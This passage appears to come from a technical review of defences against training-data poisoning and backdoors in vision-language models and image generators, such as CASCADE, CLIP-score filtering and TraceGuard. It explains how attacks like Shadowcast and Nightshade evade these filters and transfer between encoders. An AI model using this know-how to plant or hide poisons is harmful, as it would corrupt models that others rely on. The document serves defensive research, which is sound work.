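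CASCADE fits three overlapping bell curves to the values of Δ. It accepts a pair as clean if the pair has a probability above 0.8 of belonging to the lowest curve, and it treats the 100 pairs with the largest Δ as strong suspects. The remaining pairs go to the second stage.

On its own, the first stage accepts too few clean pairs. A model trained on the pairs this stage accepted classified 30% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 58% when both stages were used.

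### The second stage: does the caption resemble those of the suspects?

The second stage uses only the captions. It embeds each remaining caption and computes its average cosine similarity to the captions of the 100 suspects. One minus that average is the caption's nonconformity score, which measures how much it differs from the suspects' captions. Captions with the same false label tend to have similar embeddings, so another "photo of a banana" should get a low score and a caption about a road trip a high one.

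To turn the score into a decision, CASCADE uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with a reference group by rank. It also scores each suspect against the other 99, then computes

p = (1 + the number of suspects with a score at least as high as the candidate's) / 101

The starting assumption is that the candidate is poisoned, so a small p counts as evidence that it is clean. If only three suspects are as unusual as the candidate, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. That is below a limit of 0.05, so CASCADE would accept the pair as clean.

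A poisoned pair that reaches this test is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of being accepted at that limit. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the candidate poison and the suspects are like draws from the same population, so their order carries no information. The candidate is then equally likely to hold any of the 101 ranks, so its chance of being among the five most unusual is 5/101.

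CASCADE doesn't strictly meet this condition. It selects the suspects with the largest Δ, so they are the most extreme poisons rather than a random sample. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumption an idealisation. To support it, they report that 92% to 98% of the 100 suspects were poisoned. Even a group made up entirely of poisons can be unrepresentative, but the assumption is fairly plausible when an attacker assigns stock captions without regard to the image. The purity figures cover eight attacks but omit the label-consistent one, where the suspects seem most likely to be mostly clean.

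Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee does not cover poisons that the first stage has already accepted as clean. Since p can't fall below 1/101, any limit under about 1% would reject every pair the second stage tests. The strictest useful limit is therefore about 1%, which still allows an expected 165 misses if 16,500 poisons reach the test. That is more than twice the number of poisons Bansal and colleagues needed for a working backdoor.

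The measured results are much better than that. At full recall, CASCADE removed 5.79% of clean pairs on average, a rate that would remove about 190,000 pairs from all of CC3M. In a separate test of models trained on the filtered data, the mean attack success rate fell from 80.37% to 0.12%. Their accuracy was 58.17%, compared with 59.69% for training on clean data.

After the first stage alone, BadCLIP still succeeded 89.27% of the time and the label-consistent attack 36.72%. Adding the second stage reduced both rates to below 1%, which is hard to explain. The published procedure never re-examines pairs that the first stage has accepted, so any poisons among them should still be in the training set. The extra clean data may have diluted them, but dilution would have to have had a large effect.

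### What CASCADE needs from the attacker's captions

The first stage relies on false captions. If a caption describes its image correctly, the generated embedding should represent much the same content, and Δ should be small. A feature-collision poison could produce a large Δ only if the alteration also misleads the scoring encoder.

The second stage needs poisons with similar captions, and enough of them among the suspects to show what they have in common. It can tolerate many clean pairs among the suspects. When Chen and colleagues deliberately filled 80% of a group of 50 suspects with clean pairs, the AUROC stayed above 0.87 for all eight attacks tested. Shadowcast's captions share a subject, so the second stage might detect them if the first supplied a few. However, accurate captions about low-fuel lights share that subject too, and the filter would probably discard them along with the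 poisons. Losing them would barely change average accuracy over a thousand kinds of object.

Attackers who know about CASCADE can weaken it, so that it removes most of the danger rather than nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues tested three attacks designed against both stages, and the AUROC fell from 0.9867 to between 0.9385 and 0.9577. The share of clean pairs lost at full recall rose from 5.79% to as much as 11.38%. After filtering, the attacks succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% without a defence.

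### Giving an image another caption

A defender can also separate images from false captions without deciding which pairs are poisoned. OTCCLIP, the method in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, compares the patches of each image with the words in a pool of up to 10,000 captions. In every other pass through the data, it trains on each image with the best-matching caption from the pool instead of the image's original caption. A picture of a dog with a caption about a boat will usually get a caption about a dog.

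The OTCCLIP paper tested this on a million pairs from CC3M, with an attack that attaches false captions to particular pictures. The attack succeeded 93.75% of the time without a defence and never with OTCCLIP, which chooses new captions by matching image patches to words. When whole-image CLIP embeddings were used to choose the captions instead, it succeeded 12.5% of the time. These rates are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that the test used only 16 pictures and that matching patches to words stopped the attack on just two more of them than whole-image embeddings did.

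*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) also keeps all the data, but gives less weight in training to pairs whose image patches fit the caption poorly. Neither method produces a list of suspect pairs for a person to review. OTCCLIP offers little obvious protection when the original caption is true, since the best match for an altered picture of a fuel light may well be another caption about fuel.

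## How often does the check catch captions that are true?

Two studies have tested an image–caption filter on poisons with true captions, and in both it did far worse than on poisons with false captions. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested poisons aimed at image generators, and *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran the CLIP score on 19 attacks, including Shadowcast. Based on the geometry, the check should work only with scores from the target encoder, which neither study reports.

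### Nightshade and the alignment filter

Nightshade attacks text-to-image models. A poison for the word "dog" pairs a photograph of a dog with a true caption about the dog, but the attacker has slightly altered the photograph so that the model's image encoder represents it like a picture of a cat. After training on enough of these pairs, the model draws cats when people ask for dogs.

Nightshade and Shadowcast both teach a model to link one concept's features with another concept's words, so their poisoned pairs look the same to a filter. They damage different concepts because their target models work in opposite directions. An image generator goes from words to features, so Nightshade makes it misdraw the concept named in the caption, whereas Shadowcast makes a vision-language model, which goes from features to words, misdescribe the concept whose features the poison imitates. Shan and colleagues,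 who wrote the Nightshade paper, call the imitated concept the destination concept, while Xu and colleagues, who wrote the Shadowcast paper, call it the original concept.

Some of these poisons are probably already on the web. Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app for artists who want to deter companies from training on their work without permission, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days.

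The defence tests used 300 poisons for each attacked concept, and the concepts included both objects and art styles. There were two generators, one trained from scratch on a million captioned images and the other a Stable Diffusion XL model trained further on 100,000. An alignment model (a CLIP-style pair of encoders) scored every image–caption pair. The cutoff removed 10% of clean pairs from LAION.

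| Poison | Recall | Precision | Clean false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched caption | 89% | 91% | 10% |
| Nightshade | 47% | 63% | 10% |

Removing the flagged Nightshade pairs before training lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points. A recall of 47% leaves 159 of 300 poisons in the data. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion XL, attacks with 100, 200 and 300 poisons succeeded 85%, 96% and 97% of the time, so going from 300 to 159 lowers the success rate very little. Even 50 poisons gave success rates of 70% to 80% across the models, and the filter would have had to remove five out of six poisons to leave that few. The same recall would help somewhat more against an attacker who got only 100 poisons into the data, since about 53 would remain.

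The precision figures are less informative because they depend on the mix of pairs in the test. With recall R, precision P and false positive rate F, the number of clean pairs per poison is

R(1 − P) / (F × P)

There are about 0.9 clean pairs per poison for the mismatched captions and 2.8 for Nightshade, both far fewer than in a real training set.

The filter still caught Nightshade poisons almost five times as often as it removed clean pairs. The alterations may have shifted the alignment model's features a little. The choice of clean data may also have helped. LAION's makers had already discarded pairs with low CLIP scores, so few very poor pairs should remain, and a modest drop in score could be enough to put a poison among the lowest-scoring tenth. In an unfiltered web crawl, more clean pairs would score badly and the same drop would be harder to spot. This is an inference, because Shan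 and colleagues don't report scores for the same photographs and captions before the alteration, which would be the obvious control.

### Their explanation, and a custom scorer

Shan and colleagues conclude that the alterations change an image's features inside the generator but have little effect on the alignment model. They attribute this to training. An alignment model is trained to match pictures with text, so it tends to focus on high-level content. A generator's image encoder is trained to reconstruct pictures and may be more sensitive to fine detail, which a small pixel change can disturb.

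That explanation is plausible for generators, but it doesn't fit LLaVA well, because LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP and was therefore trained to match images with text. If an independent CLIP-style scorer also misses Shadowcast poisons, the reason can't be that one encoder learned to match text and the other to reconstruct images. The two encoders would have to differ in some other way, such as size, resolution or training data.

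The study also suggests, but leaves to future work, that a developer might customise an alignment model so that the attacker's alterations affect it as well. The scoring encoder would then make the same mistakes as the target encoder. Building one for a generator would take real work, because an encoder trained to reconstruct images has no matching text encoder, but a developer tuning LLaVA-1.5 can start from CLIP's public text encoder.

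### Replacing every caption

Shan and colleagues also tried replacing all the captions with new ones written by BLIP, an image-captioning model. This lowered the attack's success by less than 6 points.

They explain that BLIP often captioned an altered photograph of a dog as a dog or something related. The generator therefore learned from nearly the same poison as before, in which cat-like features were paired with the word "dog".

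The result is also evidence of what an independent model recognises in the poisons. A caption that names the dog shows that the captioner recognised what people see, whereas a middling similarity score can have many causes. Shan and colleagues say that captioning models mostly build on alignment models and share their blind spot. The term fits even though the model recognises the picture correctly, because a defence works only if the model makes the same mistake as the generator's encoder.

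A related attack gets past the check without any feature collision. The poisoned images in *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) contain a small, visible logo, blended in to look natural, which the trained generator later reproduces in its own pictures. The caption still describes everything except the logo, and the paper reports that adding the logo barely changes an image's CLIP score. It concludes that CLIP-based filtering is easy to bypass.

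### Nineteen attacks, one filter

Li and colleagues used the CLIP score as a baseline for TraceGuard, their filter, which compares each pair with its neighbours in the dataset. They reproduced 19 attacks from the original papers or code, at the original poison rates. Judging by its false positive rates, the baseline seems to have removed roughly the lowest-scoring 5% of each dataset. It presumably used the study's default encoder, CLIP ViT-B/32, which is smaller than the CLIP model in LLaVA-1.5.

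| Attack | Caption of the poisoned pair | Poisons removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning (Carlini and Terzis) | False | 100.00% | 4.82% |
| MM-Poison (Yang and colleagues) | False | 99.68% | 4.74% |
| Patch Backdoor (Carlini and Terzis) | False | 97.40% | 4.55% |
| BadSem | Partly false | 13.20% | 4.67% |
| TokenSwap | Partly false | 6.27% | 3.87% |
| CBV (Guo and colleagues) | True | 7.60% | 4.91% |
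| MP-Nav | True | 0.00% | 5.09% |
| Shadowcast | True | 0.00% | 5.18% |

The filter's mean recall across the 19 attacks was 36.54%, but recall was above 93% for six attacks and below 27% for the other thirteen.

The high figures show that the baseline filter worked, since a broken one would not have caught every targeted poison while removing under 5% of the clean data.

Some false captions also get through. BadSem and TokenSwap poisons teach a model to describe concepts or relations wrongly, but much of the caption can still fit the picture. If the picture shows a dog chasing a ball and the caption says the ball is chasing the dog, the cosine similarity may hardly change. The check therefore works best when the caption describes a completely different picture.

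The CBV result is weak evidence. Guo and colleagues' method is a natural comparison because it leaves existing captions unchanged, but in Li and colleagues' reproduction the attack succeeded only 4.4% of the time even without a defence. Letting those poisons through therefore did little harm. Shadowcast, by contrast, succeeded 97.17% of the time without a defence, and filtering by CLIP score lowered that by only 0.17 points.

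### MP-Nav, and a fall in attack success with no poisons removed

MP-Nav is an add-on to existing poisoning attacks. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) write in *MP-Nav* that earlier attacks chose at random which concepts to confuse and which examples to poison. Random choices often weaken the attack, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the poison can become too diluted to work at all. MP-Nav makes these choices deliberately. Their paper covers image search as well as question answering, but Li and colleagues tested MP-Nav only in instruction tuning, on the same dataset as Shadowcast. Li and colleagues describe MP-Nav's pairs as plausible on their own, so it probably builds on Shadowcast in their test.

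An attacker who selects poisons better needs fewer of them, so each one that a filter misses does more damage. Li and colleagues' MP-Nav attack succeeded 94.33% of the time, apparently with only about 20 poisons.

The CLIP score removed none of the poisons, yet the attack's success fell by 12.67 points after filtering. Reported without the clean-removal rate, this fall would make the filter look partly effective. Since every poison stayed in the data, the fall must have come from the removal of clean pairs or from chance variation in training. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues removed randomly chosen clean pairs and kept every poison, and success still fell from 94.33% to 76.00%. Both results come from single training runs, so a change of 10 or 20 points in this attack's success rate isn't good evidence that a filter has found any poisons.

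### Did the filter do worse than chance?

Removing 5% of a dataset at random should remove about 5% of the poisons. Filtering by CLIP score removed none of the Shadowcast or MP-Nav poisons, which suggests that the score ranked them as cleaner than the clean data. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how many poisons there were.

Li and colleagues' description of the set-up names the dataset for both attacks, cc-sbu-align, the same one that Xu and colleagues used. It doesn't give the number of poisons, but the results allow an estimate. Every recall figure for Shadowcast is a whole percentage, including 2%, 3% and 14%, as one would expect with 100 poisons. Every figure for MP-Nav is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20. The chance that random removal of 5% would miss all of them is then

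MP-Nav: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Shadowcast: 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The MP-Nav result could easily be luck. The Shadowcast result probably isn't, so it needs an explanation.

Shadowcast's captions may fit their pictures unusually well. Language models wrote them from the pictures, whereas many web captions are vague or irrelevant and get the lowest CLIP scores. If the scoring encoder's embedding of the altered picture still matches what people see in it, a plain, accurate caption should keep the poison out of the lowest 5%.

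No source confirms this explanation, and the choice of dataset makes it less likely. The clean captions in cc-sbu-align are detailed descriptions written for instruction tuning. Shadowcast's captions would have a large advantage over the careless captions in a web crawl, but a much smaller one over these.

### What the score distributions add

In a second, more directly relevant experiment, Li and colleagues compared the scores of clean pairs with those of successful poisons from five attacks, including Shadowcast and MP-Nav. They divided the gap between the two medians by the interquartile range of the clean scores, which is the width of their middle half. They also report how many poisons a filter would catch if it wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs.

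For Shadowcast, the median poison was 0.55 interquartile ranges to the suspicious side of the median clean pair, which should mean a lower CLIP score. The typical poison therefore matched its caption somewhat worse than the typical clean pair, the opposite of what the caption explanation predicts. The filter still caught only 2% of the poisons because few of them were in the lowest tail of scores.

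These two facts are compatible. Most clean pairs may score well while a few score terribly, perhaps because their captions open with several sentences that describe nothing visible. The poisons could then score a little below the clean average but rarely as low as those few. In that case, a weaker form of the caption explanation could still hold, in which Shadowcast's captions seldom fit very badly, even if they don't fit better than clean captions on average.

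If clean scores roughly follow a bell curve, a looser cutoff at the poisons' median score would remove half the poisons and about 23% of the clean pairs. This is better than removing pairs at random, but few developers would discard nearly a quarter of a carefully made dataset to remove half of an attack that works with 50 poisons.

MP-Nav's median was almost the same as the clean median (a difference of −0.02 interquartile ranges). The filter caught 10% of the poisons. If there were 20, that is two, where one would be expected by chance.

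This second experiment conflicts with the main benchmark. In the benchmark, the filter removed 5.18% of clean pairs and no Shadowcast poisons. In the second experiment, it caught 2% of the Shadowcast poisons while removing 5% of clean pairs. That would be impossible with the same scores, because any poison removed at the 5% cutoff would also be removed at 5.18%. The conflict is much larger for BadCLIP, a backdoor attack. Filtering by CLIP score removed 97.73% of its poisons in the benchmark but 2% in the second experiment. Li and colleagues must have used different poisons or computed the scores differently in the two experiments, and they don't explain the gap. The median shift for Shadowcast may therefore not apply to the poisons in the benchmark.

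Catching 2 poisons out of 100 is also not clearly worse than chance, since random removal of 5% would catch two or fewer about 12% of the time. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that a strict CLIP-score cutoff is useless against Shadowcast, but much weaker evidence that it catches fewer poisons than random removal would.

### Why Nightshade's poisons were easier to catch

The recall figures of 47% for Nightshade and 0% to 2% for Shadowcast are hard to compare directly. Shan and colleagues used a cutoff that removed 10% of clean pairs instead of about 5%. That alone is unlikely to explain the gap in recall, but the studies also differed in other ways that could matter.

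Nightshade selected its captions from natural LAION pairs that focused on the concept under attack, and its clean data consisted of CLIP-filtered web pairs. Shadowcast used captions from two language models, and its clean data had detailed descriptions. This difference in clean data may have made small drops in similarity easier to detect in LAION.

The choice of concepts may also have contributed. For each Nightshade attack, Shan and colleagues picked the imitated concept at random from a list of objects or styles, so the targeted and imitated concepts were usually very different, like a hat and a banana. Three of Xu and colleagues' four tasks use more similar pairs, so the score can't fall as far.

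The two research teams also limited the alterations in different ways, so one may have changed its images more. Testing both attacks on the same clean data with the same scorer could separate these causes, but neither study includes such a test.

### No scores from the target encoder

The benchmark comes closest to testing the target encoder, but the match is uncertain. Xu and colleagues mostly made their poisons with LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, but also tried the encoders of two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. Li and colleagues followed the published configurations but don't specify which encoder they used for their poisons.

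If they used LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the scorer was a smaller model from the same CLIP family. The failure would be quite informative, since even a model closely related to the target encoder would have missed the collision. If they used another encoder, the failure would be less surprising. They repeated TraceGuard's tests with four other encoder pairs, but none included the large CLIP model in LLaVA-1.5, and they didn't report a plain CLIP score for those tests.

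No published study seems to have scored Shadowcast poisons with the encoder they were designed to target. The test would be easy to run, because the dataset has only a few thousand pairs and the large CLIP model's image and text encoders are both public. Four scores per poison would be enough. The target encoder and an independent one would each score the caption against the original picture and the altered one.

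The scores before the alteration would show whether the captions really do fit unusually well. They do if those scores were already higher than most clean scores. If the scores dropped after the alteration only in the target encoder, that would confirm the geometric prediction and mean that the zeros in Li and colleagues' table result from the choice of scorer. A drop in both encoders would show that the independent encoder partly shares the error, but not enough for a strict cutoff to catch it.

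Both scores might also drop only slightly, if at all, because a loose collision in the patch features that LLaVA-1.5 reads might barely show in the pooled vector used to compute the CLIP score. Scoring with the target encoder's own CLIP model would then fail too.

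## Do poisons made against one encoder also mislead another?

Poisons made with one model often still work when a developer trains a different model on them. However, the few direct measurements of features suggest that an alteration rarely produces the same wrong representation in a second encoder as in the first.

Up to three encoders are involved. The attacker computes the alteration with one, the developer trains a model with the target encoder, and the check uses a scoring encoder. The attacker benefits if the alteration also misleads the target encoder. If it misleads the scoring encoder, the true caption scores low, which helps the defender find the poison; otherwise the pair passes the check.

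| Collision holds in the target encoder | Collision holds in the scoring encoder | Attack | Score of the true caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Can work | Low, so the check may remove the pair |
| Yes | No | Can work | Normal, so the pair passes |
| No | Yes | Fails | Low, so the check may remove a harmless pair |
| No | No | Fails | Normal, so a harmless pair stays in the data |

An alteration that misleads many encoders threatens more models than one that misleads only a single public encoder, but it is also easier to find with whatever scorer the defender has. The single-encoder alteration is much harder to find with any scorer other than that encoder.

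A poison can lower the caption's score without fully colliding in the scoring encoder, because the score falls whenever the picture's embedding moves away from the concept the caption names, wherever it ends up. For example, a second encoder might not represent an altered picture of a fuel light as a check-engine light, but the alteration could still move the embedding far enough from "fuel light" to lower the score. Many transfer experiments count only matches with the attacker's chosen concept, so they can miss this weaker effect.

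### Attacks made with a different model

Xu and colleagues made Shadowcast poisons with the image encoders of two vision-language models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and added them to the training data of a third, LLaVA-1.5. The attack became less effective overall but generally still worked. Success generally rose with the share of poisons for both source models, but in the task that presents junk food as healthy, adding more poisons made with MiniGPT-v2 did not consistently raise success.

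Shan and colleagues ran a fuller comparison for Nightshade with four image generators: a latent diffusion model that they trained from scratch (LD-CC), Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. They used each generator in turn to make 200 poisons per concept, then trained all four on each set. They counted a generated picture as a success if a CLIP classifier assigned it to any concept other than the one in the prompt. With clean models, this happened less than 8% of the time.

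| Model trained on the poisons | Made with LD-CC | Made with SD V2 | Made with SD XL | Made with DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| SD V2 | 76% | 87% | 85% | 81% |
| SD XL | 72% | 78% | 91% | 80% |
| DeepFloyd | 79% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

Poisons succeed 72% to 90% of the time, and about 83% on average, when the attacker's model differs from the model being attacked. When the two models are the same, the average is 91%, with a high of 96%. Poisons made with Stable Diffusion XL carried over best. Shan and colleagues suggest that this stronger model extracts more general features, which other models are more likely to share.

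### Why these rates say little about a scoring encoder

Attack success levels off as poisons are added, so a high success rate can hide a large loss of transfer. Just 50 poisons made for the attacked model gave success rates of 70% to 80%. If three-quarters of the 200 transferred poisons had done nothing, the remaining 50 might have produced rates not far below those in the table. A filter has to recognise each poison separately, so adding more poisons doesn't make up for poor transfer.

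Training can also pick up a shift that many examples share, even when it is too small to make any one of them stand out. Suppose an alteration lowers every poison's caption score by half a standard deviation in the scoring encoder. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff that removes 5% of clean pairs will remove only about 13% of the poisons. That shift, repeated over dozens of examples about one concept, might be enough to change what a model learns.

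Some of Shadowcast's success could occur without transfer. If an alteration has no effect on LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the attacker has only added up to 200 ordinary pictures with true captions that heavily emphasize one idea. A model that trains on many photographs of Joe Biden may start to name him when shown other politicians, and one that trains on many captions about nutrition may start to praise junk food. A control using the same captions with the unaltered pictures would measure this effect.

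This explanation doesn't work for Nightshade, because if the alteration has no effect, a dog photograph with a caption about a dog is a good training example and should help a generator draw dogs. The Nightshade table is therefore stronger evidence that alterations carry over between models, at least between image generators.

Nightshade also gives the clearest reason not to infer one kind of transfer from the other, because Shan and colleagues' CLIP-style filter still missed more than half of the poisons. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the CLIP-score filter removed none of the Shadowcast poisons.

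### What theory predicts

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) examine failed attacks in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, while attacks on its internal features transfer only if the two models arrange their features in nearly the same way. This seems at first to imply that feature collisions made against one encoder should not mislead another.

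Their simplest case has two networks that always give the same output, but the second network's features are a rotated copy of the first's. Take a small vector that does the most damage when someone adds it to the first network's features, and add the same vector to the second's. If the rotation is random and the features have H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is roughly

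√(2 / (πH))

With 1,024 dimensions this is about 2.5%, and the effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

A poison is different because the attacker delivers it as a picture. The attacker chooses the pixels by looking at features, but each encoder then computes its own features from those pixels. Let F be the attacker's encoder, x_p the poison, x_o the original-concept picture it imitates, and G = QF a second encoder whose features are a rotated copy of F's. A rotation Q leaves lengths unchanged, so

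‖G(x_p) − G(x_o)‖ = ‖Q(F(x_p) − F(x_o))‖ = ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖

The collision transfers perfectly in the same situation where an added feature vector almost always fails to transfer. So the theory is no reason to expect poisons to mislead only the encoder they were made against.

Real encoders, however, are not rotated copies of each other. Two encoders can agree closely on ordinary photographs and still react differently to a pixel change that was absent from both training sets, and only experiments can show how often that happens. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture and data, differing only in their random starting point. Pixel attacks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that the attacker had not used. Attacks on internal features mostly failed to transfer. They transferred best at the first layer, perhaps because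 the networks had not yet diverged much there.

### What happens to the features in a second encoder

The most direct recent measurement showed almost no transfer, though it used very unusual images. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) added coloured dots to a blank white image until an encoder matched it to a chosen target better than to 999 alternatives. They used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with patches of 16 or 32 pixels (B/16 and B/32), and DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions.

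Images made against CLIP B/16 matched their target best 93.9% of the time on that encoder, and images made against DINOv3 did so 85.5% of the time on DINOv3. They did little better than chance on other encoders.

| Made for | Tested on | Target ranked first | Target in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | CLIP B/32 | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| CLIP B/32 | CLIP B/16 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| CLIP B/16 | DINOv3 B/16 | 0.6% | 2.1% |
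| DINOv3 B/16 | CLIP B/16 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Chance | | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Transfer between two CLIP models of nearly the same design was hardly better than transfer between CLIP and DINOv3. If poisons transferred this poorly, a defender who scored data with a different size of CLIP would find almost no sign of a collision in the target encoder.

Poisons made from real photographs may well behave differently. A blank image has no real content for the attacker to suppress, but an altered photograph of a fuel light still contains a fuel light, which both encoders may recognise. Mild JPEG compression also sharply reduced the dotted images' matches even on the original encoder, whereas Shadowcast still worked in three of four tasks after compression. An alteration that survives compression presumably depends less on exact pixel values, and might transfer better too. The dotted-image test also counts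 only matches with the chosen target, so it doesn't measure how far the images' embeddings moved in other directions.

Experiments with altered photographs suggest that related models share more of their errors. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) tested attacks on models that match images with text, and reports better transfer between similar models. It counts two versions of CLIP as similar even though one image encoder is a transformer and the other a convolutional network. The two share a training method, which may matter as much as the type of network. The attacks changed the text as well as the image and were designed to transfer, so the results probably overstate how well an ordinary poison would transfer.

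Encoders less similar to the target can remain largely correct. According to *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026), ALIGN, an image–text model with a quite different architecture, can still recognise pictures altered to mislead CLIP. The paper calls this "proxy adversarial robustness", because the protection comes from using a different model rather than a hardened one. Used alone, such an encoder would miss a feature-collision poison, but it would be a good second check on pictures that the target encoder misrepresents.

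Transfer may be weak partly because encoders rely on different parts of a picture. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) maps the image patches that matter most to each encoder and finds that one encoder spreads importance over several regions while another concentrates it on a few patches. An alteration to the regions one encoder relies on may therefore miss those that matter to the other. The paper also finds that the patches most important to an encoder differ from those LLaVA emphasises when it writes an answer, so even a scorer that uses the target encoder measures something slightly different from what affects the finished model.

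The same distance between features can mean different things in different encoders. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) measures how far patch features moved in 15 altered pictures, using two sizes of CLIP, SigLIP, EVA02 and DINOv2. The average cosine distance was 0.13 to 0.18 per picture in DINOv2 but only about 0.05 in CLIP B/32. The paper attributes CLIP's small figure to its coarse grid of 7 by 7 patches, compared with 37 by 37 in DINOv2. To judge whether 0.05 is small for CLIP B/32, one would also need to know how far apart it places two ordinary photographs of the same thing.

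The places where the features moved also varied from picture to picture. In all five encoders, the average correlation between the maps for different pictures was between −0.03 and 0.12, so a defender can't look for one fixed pattern of damage.

There is less evidence on the effect of training data alone. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four large CLIP-type models that it describes as having the same architecture but different training datasets. Their error rates on pictures in unusual artistic styles were all between 6.3% and 9.5%. But with some masks that cover parts of the picture, the version of MetaCLIP trained on 400 million pairs did better than the one trained on a much larger collection. Different data can therefore change which alterations cause errors. The study doesn't test whether an alteration made against one model misleads another,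 so a defender can't assume that retraining the same architecture on new data gives an independent scorer.

Attacks with no chosen target may be more likely to affect other encoders. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) proposes using CLIP to detect images altered to make another classifier give any wrong answer. This can work only if the alteration also affects CLIP. The narrower changes in a feature-collision poison may not have a similar effect on other encoders, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is small for Shadowcast.

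### A test that uses disagreement

Weak transfer between encoders makes a single independent scorer nearly useless for finding feature-collision poisons, but it also lets a defender tell a poison from a bad caption by comparing scores from the target encoder and an independent one. The poison should score low only with the target encoder, while the bad caption should score low with both because it doesn't fit the picture.

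The two encoders use different scales, so the defender first has to standardise the scores. For each encoder, let m be the mean score over the whole dataset and σ the standard deviation. A pair with score s then has the standardised score

z = (s − m) / σ

Write z_T for the target encoder and z_I for the independent one. The disagreement is

D = z_I − z_T

A simple rule flags a pair if z_T is below −2 and z_I is above −1. In an invented example, the target encoder's scores have a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the independent encoder's have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.03.

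| Pair | Target score | z_T | Independent score | z_I | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel light, true caption | 0.310 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fuel light, road-trip caption | 0.170 | −3.0 | 0.036 | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| Altered fuel light, true caption | 0.190 | −2.5 | 0.117 | −0.1 | 2.4 |

The rule flags only the altered picture. With the target encoder alone, the road-trip caption would look even more suspicious than the poison.

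A mismatched-caption poison scores low with both encoders, as a clean pair with a poor caption does, so this rule would miss it. The defender still needs an ordinary cutoff to catch false captions. That cutoff would also catch feature-collision poisons whose alteration transfers fully, but it would remove clean pairs with poor captions too.

Partial transfer is harder to detect because it splits the signal between the independent score and the disagreement. Suppose the alteration lowers the caption's standardised score by Δ in the target encoder and by tΔ in the independent one, where t is the share that transfers. The disagreement then grows by (1 − t)Δ. If the target score drops by 2.4 standard deviations and half of that transfers, the independent score falls by only 1.2 and the disagreement grows by only 1.2, which plenty of clean pairs would match.

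How well the rule works also depends on how closely the two encoders agree on clean data. If their standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of D among clean pairs is

√(2(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.8 this is about 0.63, and for ρ = 0.5 it is 1. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the defender flags every pair whose D is above 2.4. Among 3,500 clean pairs, the defender would wrongly flag fewer than one on average when ρ = 0.8, and about 29 when ρ = 0.5. If there are 50 poisons and their disagreements centre on 2.4, the defender would catch about 25 of them either way. Real scores have longer tails than a bell curve, so there would probably be more false alarms.

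A pair chosen for its very low target score will tend to get a less extreme score from any second scorer, because the two scorers don't agree perfectly. With a correlation of 0.5, clean pairs with a z_T of −3 have an average z_I of only −1.5. Some of them will score above −1 by chance, so a reviewer should expect some clean pairs among those the rule flags.

A defender therefore wants an independent encoder that agrees with the target on ordinary captions but not on altered pictures. Another model from the CLIP family will probably agree well on clean data, but may share some of the target's errors. A more distantly related model is less likely to be misled, but may also disagree with the target about small objects, text in the picture or unusual subjects. ALIGN can recognise pictures altered to mislead CLIP, which suggests that a useful compromise exists. DINOv3 looks independent enough,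 but the SPOOK experiments used it without a text encoder, and in that form it can't score captions.

The defender can measure the correlation on a trusted clean sample before screening, but would need a small set of known poisons to test how the encoders react to them. The target encoder's score also has to fall, which may not happen if the two concepts are similar or the collision is loose.

### The nearest published tests

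No published study seems to have tried this rule on feature-collision poisons in training data. The closest comparison comes from image classifiers. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, introduced a defence called CGD, which compares CLIP with a classifier trained on the suspect data. (They are a different team from the one behind Shadowcast.)

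CGD calculates two losses for each picture, one from CLIP and one from the suspect classifier early in training, after five passes through the data. A loss measures how badly a model's prediction fits the given label. A high CLIP loss suggests a false label, while an unusually low classifier loss suggests a hidden trigger, because a classifier quickly becomes confident about pictures that contain one. CGD converts both losses to percentile ranks to put them on the same scale, then retrains the classifier to unlearn the suspicious examples.

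CGD reduced average attack success from 97.2% to 0.2% across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. For each of the three attacks that left the labels correct, success fell to 0.1% or less. CGD also remained effective with other outside models. Average success after the defence was 2.3% with SigLIP in place of CLIP, and 1.5% with ImageBind, another model that links images and text.

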